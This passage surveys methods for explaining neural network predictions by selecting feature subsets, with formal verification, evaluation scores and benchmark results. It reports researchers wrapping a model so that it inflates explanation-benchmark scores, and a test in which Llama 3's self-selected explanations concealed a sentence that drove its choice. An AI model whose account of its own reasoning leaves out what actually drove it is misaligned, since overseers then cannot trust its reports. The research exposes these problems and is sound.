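Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, looks for a rule such as "a = 1 and c = 1". Sampled inputs that satisfy the rule must keep the original predicted class with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.95. The search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each possible condition and then extends the best few candidates. It draws extra samples for candidates that are hard to tell apart. If several rules pass, it prefers the one that applies to the most inputs. For the input a = 1,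 b = 0, c = 1, the best first condition is a = 1, which keeps the class 75% of the time, and adding c = 1 raises this to 100%.

For images, researchers often optimise the whole mask at once. They let each mask digit take any value between 0 and 1, blend each pixel with a blurred or random one in that proportion, and use gradients to shrink the mask while keeping the output high. Scattered pixels can keep the output high because of quirks in the network, so most methods also require the mask to be smooth.

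Rate-distortion explanations, from Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), give this search a precise objective. With f as the network's output again and N as random values for the removed features, the method minimises

E[ (f(x) − f(x_S, N_R))² ] + λ|S|.

The first term, the distortion, is 0.32 for the three-bit input when no features are kept, 0.16 when a is kept, and 0 when a and c are kept. The best subset is {a, c} for λ below 0.16 and the empty set for λ above 0.16. On two image datasets, the method did better than established ones, especially when it kept few pixels, but the comparison relied on the same kind of randomisation that the method is built to withstand.

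None of these searches proves that a set is sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked how often the sets from Anchors and SIS were sufficient, using 100 images from each of three datasets. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, and they allowed every pixel outside the set to change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 17% of traffic signs, and those from SIS for 22%, 0% and 6%. Evidently, a set can preserve the prediction under typical changes but not under the worst one. The comparison does not give the sizes of the Anchors and SIS sets, so part of the problem may be that they kept fewer pixels.

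### Proofs from a verifier

Given a range of values for each input feature, a neural network verifier either proves that the class stays the same throughout or finds a counterexample, meaning an input for which the class changes. The standard way to find a minimal sufficient set is to drop features one at a time:

1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, along with any that are already free, and run the verifier.
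3. If the class cannot change, leave the feature free. If it can, fix the feature permanently.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

One pass over the features is enough. Freeing more features can only add ways to change the predicted class, so a feature that failed the test once would fail it again later.

The order in which features are tested affects the result. For a = b = c = 1, testing a, then b, then c gives {a, c}, while starting with c gives {a, b}. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues got sets averaging 153 pixels when they ordered the pixels by the output's sensitivity to each one, 176 when they ordered them by Shapley values, and 231 when they kept the original order.

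Features that each pass a separate test cannot always be freed together, so testing them all separately, though faster, does not work. When a = b = c = 1, for example, bits b and c each pass alone, but the class can flip if both are freed. Boumazouza and colleagues instead use the verifier's bounds to calculate the most that each free feature could add to a rival class's score relative to the predicted one. If, for every rival class, these amounts add up to less than the predicted class's lead, the whole group is safe to free. Choosing the largest safe group is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible within a weight limit. On medium and large networks, this method gave smaller sets in less time than VeriX+, the leading earlier method.

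### Speeding up the proofs with smaller networks

Verification is NP-hard in the worst case, and explaining one image takes hundreds of verifier calls. Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by running most of the calls on a smaller network, which they build by merging neurons that behave similarly. The smaller network outputs a range for each class score that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class, the proof also holds for the original network.

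If the proof fails, the program looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the predicted class changes there too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise, merging neurons may have caused the failure, so the program splits some of them again and repeats the test. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each step. With enough time, it reaches the same minimal set as the standard method.

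The table gives the average number of pixels in the set when the time limit ran out, followed by the average time to finish without a limit. The time limits were 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

| Images | Total pixels | Standard: pixels kept | Merged neurons: pixels kept | Standard: time | Merged neurons: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 409 | 204 | 208 s | 122 s |
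| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 1,024 | 502 | 231 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Anchors took about a second per image, while SIS took 323 seconds per digit, longer than the proof took. On the traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in the proven sets lay on the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors, so the proven sets also better match what people would point to.

### Smallest sets for additive networks

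Dropping features one at a time finds a minimal set, but finding a smallest set is much harder. For a general neural network, this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, so under standard assumptions it can take exponentially many verifier calls. It is hard because the search must find a set for which no assignment of the other features flips the class.

Some networks are built in a way that makes the task easier. A neural additive model computes

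f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d),

where each fᵢ is a small network that reads one feature, and it predicts class 1 if the sum is at least zero. The most that freeing feature i can lower the sum does not depend on the other features. Suppose the sum is 3.2 and four features could lower it by 0.5, 1, 1.2 and 2.5. Freeing the first three costs at most 2.7, so only the fourth has to stay. If the program frees the fourth first, it has room only for the 0.5 as well and must keep two features. That set is minimal, but it is not a smallest set.

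*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to narrow the bounds on these amounts until their order is clear, then finds a smallest set by binary search over the sorted features. The paper compares this method with dropping features one at a time, either in a fixed order or in order of sensitivity. The table gives the average number of features and time per prediction.

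| Dataset | Smallest set | Fixed order | Sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| Home equity loans | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

Replacing each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples took only five to seven seconds, but a verifier could confirm just 31% of the resulting sets on the credit data and 25% on the loan data.

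The difficulty of the problem depends on the features as well as the network. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) proves that if each feature has a short, fixed list of possible values, finding a smallest sufficient set for an additive model takes polynomial time, whereas computing Shapley values for its classifications is still #P-complete. When the features are continuous and the model's components are neural networks, even checking whether a set is sufficient is coNP-hard. The method above therefore still needs a verifier, though it mostly uses it on very small networks.

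Additive models cannot represent a switch feature. In the three-bit rule, a must outweigh b when c = 1 and b must outweigh a when c = 0, but in a sum each bit's effect is the same whatever c is. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, therefore allow components that read several features. The three-bit rule then becomes

−½ + ac + b(1 − c).

They prove that the problem is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even when each component depends on at most a fixed number of features. They also describe two ways to avoid this difficulty. If the components fall into small blocks that share no features, one can treat each block as a single component and find a smallest set in a linear number of rounds of verifier calls. Otherwise, one can require a stronger guarantee that lets a shared feature take different values in different components. For example, suppose the model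 adds the components ac and b(1 − c), and a = b = c = 1. The set {a, b} is sufficient because fixing a and b at 1 makes the sum 1 for any c. It fails the stronger test because setting c = 0 in the first component and c = 1 in the second makes both components 0. The set {a, c} passes because it fixes the first component at 1 and the second at 0.

On nine tabular datasets, the block method found smaller sets on average than dropping features one at a time, in either order. For home equity loans, it kept 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the two orders. It was faster on seven of the nine datasets. Requiring the stronger guarantee gave the smallest sets on only four datasets but was fastest on eight. Larger interactions remain difficult. With components of up to four features, the block method produced a usable set within an hour for only 32% of predictions on a bike-sharing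 dataset.

### Accepting a high probability

A guarantee over every possible value can require many features because of a few unlikely inputs. The probabilistic version lets the user choose a threshold δ. A subset S is δ-sufficient if

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ,

where f is the predicted class and z is a random input. Setting δ = 1 brings back the full guarantee, at least for inputs that can occur. Anchors looks for sets of this kind by sampling.

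Adding a feature to the set can lower the probability that the predicted class stays the same. For a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, if only a is fixed, the class stays the same with probability 0.75, because it changes only if b = 0 and c = 0. Fixing b = 0 as well lowers the probability to 0.5, because the class then depends only on c. With a threshold of δ = 0.7, {a} is sufficient but {a, b} is not.

This breaks the one-pass search, because a feature that the program couldn't drop earlier might be droppable later. Suppose the program tries to drop c first. That leaves {a, b}, with a probability of 0.5, so it keeps c. It then drops b and ends with {a, c}, although a alone would have been enough.

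Repeating the pass would fix this case, but not all cases. For example, suppose a network receives two independent bits, each 1 with probability 0.2, and predicts class 1 when they are equal. For the input (1, 1), the probability of keeping the class is 1 with both bits known, 0.2 with one known and 0.68 with neither known. With δ = 0.6, the search cannot drop either bit alone, so it keeps both, even though it could drop them together.

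*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al.) compares this problem with its counterpart for a whole domain, where the probability is averaged over all inputs x. Adding a feature to S never lowers this average. If a share p of the inputs that match on S are in class 1, two random members of that group have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². Learning another feature splits the group, and because this expression is convex in p, its average over the parts cannot be lower than before. In the three-bit example, the average is 0.625 when only a is known and 0.75 when both a and b are known, even though adding b lowers the probability for the input above.

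| Task | One input | Whole domain |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal δ-sufficient set for a decision tree, with independent features | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Minimal δ-sufficient set for a neural network, with probabilities taken from a dataset | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Approximating the size of a smallest set for a neural network | NP-hard within any bounded factor | Possible within a bounded factor, if features are independent |

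Contrastive sets show the same contrast for neural networks. But results for a whole domain do little to explain one prediction, because they give the same subset for every input. With δ = 0.75, any two of the three bits pass, including {a, b}, which leaves out the switch.

### Are guaranteed sets too large or too local?

Most proofs for images let each free pixel change only slightly, so the set identifies pixels that must stay fixed to protect the prediction from small changes. A pixel outside the set may still matter a great deal, because a limit of 0.01, for example, rules out turning a black pixel white. The size of the set depends heavily on the limit. On handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found sets averaging 59 pixels with a limit of 0.007 and 219 pixels with a limit of 0.012.

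Removing the limit on how much features can change makes the sets larger. On heart disease data, Refaeli and colleagues needed 29% of the features under their stronger guarantee when continuous features could change by at most 0.1 after standardisation. They needed 61%, or about eight of 13 features, when continuous features could take any value in the range of the training data.

Large image networks have both problems. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) made the search up to 16 times faster on small networks. But on a network with about 230,000 non-linear units, the standard method still took four hours per handwritten digit and kept 452 of 784 pixels. They describe one such set of pixels as "too large to be meaningful". The verifier found no counterexamples for these digits. It kept pixels only because it ran out of time, so many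 may have been unnecessary.

The remedy is to separate the pixels for which the verifier finds a counterexample from those it cannot decide. Later tests let the undecided pixels vary, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The total stayed almost the same, at 457 pixels, but 207 of them now had a counterexample, and the search took about 75 minutes. In one image, these pixels traced a change that would turn the digit into another.

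The objection is much weaker for tabular data. Four of 30 measurements are a short explanation of a breast cancer prediction, and the proof rules out failures that sampling would miss. But that result depends on the network being additive and covers only a limited region around the input. For a large image network, a proven set is currently more useful for testing how easily small changes can flip the prediction than for giving a short list of reasons for it.

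## How can a selection be scored when the right answer is unknown?

When a network classifies a film review or an X-ray, nobody knows for certain which features it relied on. People can mark the features they would use, but the network may use others. Researchers therefore hide some features and measure how predictions change. These scoring methods differ mainly in which model makes the predictions and whether it was trained to handle missing features.

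### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced two scores for a ranking of features. The deletion score is the area under a curve that plots the network's probability for the class against the fraction of the image's pixels removed, starting with the most important. A good ranking makes the probability drop quickly, so a smaller area is better. The insertion score is computed by adding pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a larger area is better. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) adapts both scores to networks that locate objects, by plotting how similar the network's output is to the original detection.

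The area is roughly the average height of the curve. If Sₖ contains the top k of d features,

deletion = Σ v(all features except Sₖ) / (d + 1),

insertion = Σ v(Sₖ) / (d + 1),

where k runs from 0 to d. Take the three-bit input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, and average the output over removed bits. The order a, c, b has a deletion score of 0.55 and an insertion score of 0.75. Starting with c instead of a gives the same deletion score but a lower insertion score of 0.70, because c is useless until a is known.

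The two scores can also rank methods differently on real images. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharp importance maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. This helps explain why RISE does well on insertion while the paper's own method does well on deletion. The paper favors deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black one that looks nothing like it. But deletion also ends with an empty image, so much of its curve depends on how the network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

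### Post-hoc accuracy

L2X returns a subset rather than a full ranking, so Chen and colleagues needed a score for a single subset. They replaced the unselected features with zeros, ran the original network again, and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same:

post-hoc accuracy = Pr( class of f(x_S, 0_R) = class of f(x) ).

L2X scored 90.8% on this measure using ten words per film review. The measure doesn't reflect the model's confidence, so a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.99 to 0.51 counts as no change.

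Zeros can also contribute to a selector's post-hoc accuracy. The three-bit network outputs 0.1 when all its inputs are zero, so it predicts class 0. A selector could therefore keep nothing for every input in class 0. For inputs in class 1, it could keep b when c = 0, and both a and c when c = 1. Its post-hoc accuracy would be 100%, even though half its explanations would be empty.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

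DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, measure changes in probability instead of changes in class, and they test the unselected features as well as the selected ones. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. With f as the probability of the class that the network originally predicted, its two scores are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without S),

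sufficiency = f(x) − f(S alone).

High comprehensiveness means the network becomes less confident without the selected words. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because it means the selected words alone keep the probability high. DeYoung and colleagues score a ranking by averaging each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

If we again average over removed bits, selecting a alone from the three-bit input gives a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0.2. Selecting a and c gives 0.6 and 0. Selecting all three bits lowers comprehensiveness to 0.4, because b = 0, which is evidence for the wrong class, is then removed too.

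On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random scores. Attention weights agreed better with the words people had marked. An explanation can therefore look right to a reader without containing the words that most affect the network.

DeYoung and colleagues did not claim these were the best possible measures. Like the earlier scores, the measures require running the original network on inputs with pieces missing, so a low probability could mean either that important words are gone or that the text has become strange.

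### Raising the scores without better explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much room this leaves for manipulation. They trained a detector to tell whether a text was an original, the selected words alone, or the text with the selected words removed. In the last two cases, the detector also identified the class that the explanation was for. They then wrapped the original network in a simple program:

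1. If the text is an original, return the network's usual output.
2. If it contains only selected words, return a probability of 1 for the class they explain.
3. If it is what remains after their removal, return a probability of 0 for that class.

The wrapped model makes the same predictions on ordinary texts as long as the detector recognises them, and the explanations stay the same too. In the table for film reviews, each explanation is the top 10% of words, and lower sufficiency is better, as in ERASER. (Hsia and colleagues reverse its sign.)

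| Method | Comprehensiveness: original | Comprehensiveness: wrapped | Sufficiency: original | Sufficiency: wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The network's F1 score stayed at 92.4. Sufficiency had little room to improve, since the original network already gave the predicted class an average probability of 85.8% from the selected words alone. But it still gave that class 77.7% without them, so comprehensiveness could rise a lot.

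Even random words can score well this way. On a reading comprehension dataset, wrapping the model raised the comprehensiveness of random words from 0.10 to 0.75, while the best score for any method without the wrapper was 0.31.

Few researchers would cheat so openly. A more worrying problem is that two models can behave identically on every real text and still get very different scores, because the scores depend on how the models respond to masked texts, which ordinary training does not control. Hase and colleagues had suggested adding randomly masked texts to the training data so that models would be familiar with them. Other researchers train a new model for the evaluation.

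### Retraining: ROAR and FRESH

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call their version ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top t% with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The score is

ROAR(t) = test accuracy of the network retrained without the top t% of pixels.

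Lower accuracy is better, since it means that the method found pixels whose information the new network could not get elsewhere.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" makes a strong case for retraining the model after removing features. Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from lost information. A smaller test used 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the uninformative ones first. The original model's accuracy still dropped quickly, while the retrained model's stayed the same until only the four informative features were left.

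Retraining takes a lot of computation. To compare 18 methods on three image collections, Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each setting. Retraining also tests a new network, which may use different features from the one that needs explaining. If d is a copy of a, for example, the retrained network can use d instead, and ROAR will show no loss when a is removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend removing features in several stages, so that a sudden drop in accuracy shows when the last copy has gone.

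*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the positions of the removed pixels can also give the new network a cue. If a method removes a 7-shaped set of pixels from every 7, the hole still shows the digit.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness. They processed importance maps without using the network or the data, so the processing could not add information about how the network decides, but it often improved the ROAR score. They trace this to a bias towards blurry masks, which they observed on three image datasets and in ROAD, a variant of ROAR. A better ROAR score is therefore not enough to show that a map contains more information about the network.

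FRESH trains its new model on the selected features instead of the remaining ones. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, designed it mainly as a way to build an explainable text classifier. One model scores the words, an extractor turns the scores into a short snippet, and a separate classifier trains and predicts using only the snippets. When FRESH serves as a score, the measure is

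FRESH = test accuracy of a classifier trained only on the selected text.

The final classifier reads only the snippet. Unlike in L2X, the classifier's errors do not train the extractor, so training cannot directly create a code between the two. But if the extractor already uses a code, such as selecting a full stop for every positive review, the classifier can learn it.

Puli and colleagues describe FRESH differently, as a test of the text that remains after the selected words are removed. They prove that both this version and ROAR can give their best possible score to a selector that encodes. Their example is the selector that selects a when c = 1 and b when c = 0. Removing the selected bit leaves the new model with c and the other of a and b, which together carry no information about the label. The original version of FRESH also fails on this example, since a classifier trained on the selected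 bit alone does as well as one given all three.

### EVAL-X

EVAL-X avoids training on the selector's own masks. Jethani and colleagues train one surrogate model, q, on the true labels and random masks, then use it to score every selector:

EVAL-X = E[ log q(y | x_S) ].

Higher scores are better. Like REAL-X's predictor, q is trained on random masks, so it cannot learn a selector's code. EVAL-X gave results similar to those of separate models trained for each subset.

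Researchers often report the accuracy of q instead of this average, which makes the test much less sensitive. On one synthetic dataset, REAL-X selected the switch feature for every input and L2X selected it for only 24%, but their accuracies were almost the same, at 68.6% and 68.4%. Accuracy can miss such differences because it doesn't measure errors in q's probabilities. In the three-bit example, if a selector shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, q predicts the label from the value of that bit and is right 90% of the time, as it would be with every bit visible, even though it gives its prediction a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9.

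Hsia and colleagues exploited this insensitivity. They used an ordinary classifier to predict whether a film review was positive, then selected the words most typical of the predicted class, based only on how often each word occurred in training reviews of each class. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. They had counted a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so these explanations passed the test.

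Someone with access to q can search a review for one word that makes q predict the desired class. Without that access, Hsia and colleagues trained four models to imitate q and selected words by a vote among them. With 100 words, this gave an accuracy of 91.0%.

The typical words are in some sense good evidence, since a reader who saw only those words would usually guess the right class. But the classifier may not have relied on them. EVAL-X measures how well the selected values predict the label, so a selector can score well by choosing predictive values, even if its choice depended on values that it left out.

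### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a score can be sensitive to encoding:

- A score **weakly detects** encoding if no selector that encodes can reach the highest possible score.
- A score **strongly detects** encoding if every selector that does not encode scores higher than every selector that does.

EVAL-X with log-probabilities achieves the first. Its highest possible value is the average log-probability from the full input, which is −0.325 in the three-bit example. A selector reaches this value only if q can always give the same probabilities from the values shown as from the whole input. Knowing why the selector chose those values then adds no information about the label. Showing c together with the bit it points to meets this standard.

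Weak detection helps little when an explanation has to be short. No selector limited to showing one bit can reach −0.325. An encoding selector that shows a or b depending on c scores −0.441, while always showing a, the best constant choice, scores −0.611 and doesn't encode. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector, because it scores the encoding selector higher. Puli and colleagues prove that this selector is optimal under the one-bit limit, so a user who follows EVAL-X would choose it.

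The guarantee also assumes that q has learned the right probabilities. Suppose q wrongly treats one pure-noise feature as proof of class 1 and another as proof of class 0. A selector can then get a perfect score by showing q whichever noise feature matches the label. q could plausibly make such errors on short explanations, because they look little like the random masks it learned from.

### STRIPE-X

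To get strong detection, Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − αφ, where φ = E[ I(E_S; Y | x_S) ].

E_S indicates whether the selector chooses exactly the subset S. The mutual information is computed among inputs that share the same visible values, so φ is zero if and only if the selector does not encode.

When a = 1, the three-bit selector shows a in half of cases. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 when a is shown and 0.5 when it isn't. Someone who knows only that a = 1 has an uncertainty of 0.611 nats about the label (nats are the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). Learning whether the selector chose a reduces this uncertainty to an average of 0.509 nats. The difference, φ, is about 0.10 nats.

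The table compares four selectors at α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used. The ROAR column shows the log loss of a model retrained on the remaining bits. Higher is better in the three score columns.

| Bits shown | ROAR | EVAL-X | φ | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | 0.693 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| Only the bit that c points to | 0.693 | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
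| Always a | 0.509 | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
| Always c | 0.509 | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |

A selector that doesn't encode cannot get a STRIPE-X score below the negative entropy of the label, which is −0.69 when two classes are equally common. A score below this bound is therefore a sign of encoding, even without another selector for comparison.

Estimating φ requires another model to predict whether the selector would have chosen S, once from the visible values alone and once from those values and the label. If the label improves the prediction, the selector encodes. Any error in the estimate is multiplied by α, so a large α can penalise a good selector. If α is too small, an encoding selector may still score well.

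The theorem guarantees a large enough α for each pair of selectors, but not one α that works for all pairs. For example, a selector might show a for every input except a random 5% of those with c = 0, for which it shows b. It encodes only slightly, so even with α = 20 its score is about −0.65, which is higher than the −0.693 for always showing c, which doesn't encode at all.

Puli and colleagues also tested the scores on images made of four patches. Each image had an upper and a lower photograph, each showing a cat or a dog, and the colour of one patch determined which photograph the label came from.

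| Patches selected | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A colour patch whose position gives away the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

The last three selectors encode. ROAR gave two of them its highest score, and EVAL-X ranked the same two above the constant choice. Only STRIPE-X scored all three below −0.69. When the researchers trained REAL-X to select one patch, for every image it chose the relevant photograph and left out the colour. STRIPE-X also flagged this as encoding.

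They then applied STRIPE-X to their test of Llama 3, whose explanations of short reviews usually left out the sentence that determined which adjective described the film. The explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497, which would not have raised suspicion. But φ was 0.114, which lowered the STRIPE-X score to −2.78, because the omitted sentence was affecting what the model selected. When a review called the writer's day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", the model selected only "hollow", but adding an instruction to reverse the adjectives changed its selection to "resplendent" alone. The calculation covered the five most common kinds of selection, which made up 8,136 of 10,000 reviews.

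### Explanations that favour one class

Many methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, explain one class at a time, so someone has to choose the class. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this choice can leak information. The methods give high scores to features that support the chosen class and low scores to features that count against it. Keeping only the top features removes the contrary evidence, which makes the class look more likely than it is.

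The problem is worst when researchers use the true label to choose which class to explain. In the three-bit example, the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 gives an output of 0.1, but the label is still 1 one time in ten. When it is, and we explain class 1, only a has a positive Shapley value. Someone who sees only a = 1 would give the label 1 a probability of 0.7. The explanation seems to predict the label much better than the full input does, but only because we used the label to choose the explanation.

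Using the network's predicted class avoids this, because the prediction depends only on the input. Jethani and colleagues prove that an explanation chosen without the true label cannot, on average, predict better than the full input. But it can still overstate the probability of an outcome for an individual patient. In their example, a hospital note says that a patient "denies chest pain". The chance of readmission might be 55% based on the whole note, but 80% based on an explanation that leaves out "denies".

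Their remedy is to score features by how close they bring the prediction for all classes to the full one. SHAP-KL computes Shapley values with

v(S) = −D( p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S) ),

where D is the KL divergence and a surrogate model estimates both sets of probabilities. In the hospital example, leaving out "denies" would cost 0.23 bits, so the word gets credit for correcting the prediction even though it counts against readmission. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output these scores directly. The researchers call such methods "distribution-aware" and count REAL-X among them.

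To compare methods, they keep the top n% of features for every n from 0 to 100 and average the surrogate's log-probability for the true label:

iAUC = E[ log q(y | x restricted to its top n% of features) ].

This is an insertion curve with EVAL-X's kind of model in place of the original network. On heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes, several methods did better with some of the features than with all of them when they used the true label to choose the class. In two cases, SHAP-KL or FastSHAP-KL also rose slightly above the full-input level. That is impossible with correct probabilities, so the excess roughly indicates the surrogate's error. It was smaller than the excess for the class-specific methods.

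Higher scores are better. SHAP-S is the class-specific counterpart of SHAP-KL and also uses a surrogate. The advantage is less clear when class-specific methods use the predicted class.

| Data | SHAP-KL | SHAP-S | Best method overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.073 | −0.095 | REAL-X, −0.068 |
| Retinal photographs | −1.596 | −1.623 | FastSHAP-KL, −1.400 |
| Hospital notes | −0.618 | −0.614 | LIME and SHAP-S, −0.614 |

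In theory, the ranking with the highest iAUC is distribution-aware, but none of these methods optimises iAUC directly. Explaining a single class is still useful when the class is the same for every input. For example, a chemist looking for new antibiotics may want to know only which parts of a molecule make it more likely to stop bacteria from growing.

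## How do the methods compare when tested?

Researchers who make up their own data don't have to guess which features matter. They write the rule that turns features into labels, so they can check a method's selections against the right answer for every input. Two measures are standard:

true positive rate (TPR) = relevant features selected / all relevant features,

false discovery rate (FDR) = irrelevant features selected / all features selected.

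For the three-bit input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the relevant features are a and c. Selecting a alone gives a TPR of 50% and an FDR of 0%. Selecting all three bits gives a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 33%. Researchers usually compute both measures for each input and then average each one across inputs.

### Six standard datasets

Papers on learned selectors often use the same six datasets, called Syn1 to Syn6. Each input has 11 independent features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^U), where U depends on the dataset:

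| Dataset | U | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | X₁X₂ | 1 and 2 |
| Syn2 | X₃² + X₄² + X₅² + X₆² − 4 | 3 to 6 |
| Syn3 | −10 sin(0.2X₇) + abs(X₈) + X₉ + e^(−X₁₀) − 2.4 | 7 to 10 |
| Syn4 | As in Syn1 if X₁₁ < 0, otherwise as in Syn2 | 11, with 1 and 2 or 3 to 6 |
| Syn5 | As in Syn1 if X₁₁ < 0, otherwise as in Syn3 | 11, with 1 and 2 or 7 to 10 |
| Syn6 | As in Syn2 if X₁₁ < 0, otherwise as in Syn3 | 11, with 3 to 6 or 7 to 10 |

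In the last three, X₁₁ is a switch feature, like bit c. Ellinson and colleagues noticed that the formula for Syn3 has sin(2X) in the L2X and INVASE papers but sin(0.2X) in the code behind both. They call the discrepancy minor, but the version in the code is probably easier, because sin(0.2X₇) is almost a straight line over the usual range of X₇, while sin(2X₇) rises and falls.

### Eight methods compared

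Ellinson and colleagues trained eight methods on 10,000 examples from each dataset and tested them on another 10,000. The table gives the median TPR and FDR over 20 runs, in that order. The random forest and the lasso select one set of features for the whole dataset.

| Method | Syn1 | Syn2 | Syn3 | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 | 99 / 4 | 97 / 3 | 98 / 4 |
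| REAL-X | 100 / 9 | 100 / 4 | 82 / 1 | 98 / 15 | 88 / 9 | 91 / 4 |
| INVASE | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 90 / 4 | 83 / 1 | 90 / 9 |
| SHAP | 64 / 36 | 95 / 5 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 38 | 74 / 38 | 72 / 28 |
| LIME | 19 / 81 | 100 / 0 | 96 / 4 | 54 / 51 | 50 / 54 | 51 / 49 |
| L2X | 30 / 70 | 75 / 25 | 43 / 57 | 44 / 65 | 53 / 57 | 53 / 47 |
| Random forest | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 67 / 40 | 67 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
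| Lasso | 0 / 100 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 25 | 58 / 55 | 56 / 50 | 60 / 40 |

Hide&Seek did best overall. On the datasets with a switch, the three methods that choose the number of features automatically did much better than the rest. On Syn1 to Syn3, where the same features matter for every input, the random forest was perfect, so these datasets don't show any benefit from local selection.

Some of the low scores are no better than chance. On Syn4, the methods that require a fixed number of features each selected five. Picking five features at random would give a TPR of 45% and an FDR of 64%, almost exactly the result for L2X. LIME also did no better than chance on Syn1.

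SHAP's TPR of 72% on Syn4 was no better than a well-chosen fixed list of features would achieve. Selecting features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11 for every input would give a TPR of 80% and an FDR of 40%. On Syn6, where the best fixed list of five features has a TPR of 60%, SHAP did gain something from adapting to the input.

### Correlated features

Features in real data are rarely independent, so Ellinson and colleagues generated new labels for the records of 30,000 credit card customers, whose monthly bills and payments are highly correlated. They used the same six rules, with the customer's age as the switch. The table gives F1 scores, which combine TPR with 100% minus FDR. A perfect score is 100.

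| Rule | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

INVASE selected exactly the relevant features under the Syn2 rule, while Hide&Seek found only 67% of them. Hide&Seek stayed ahead on the three rules with a switch, but a much larger share of the features it selected were irrelevant than before. On Syn4, this share, called the false discovery rate (FDR), rose from 4% to 34%.

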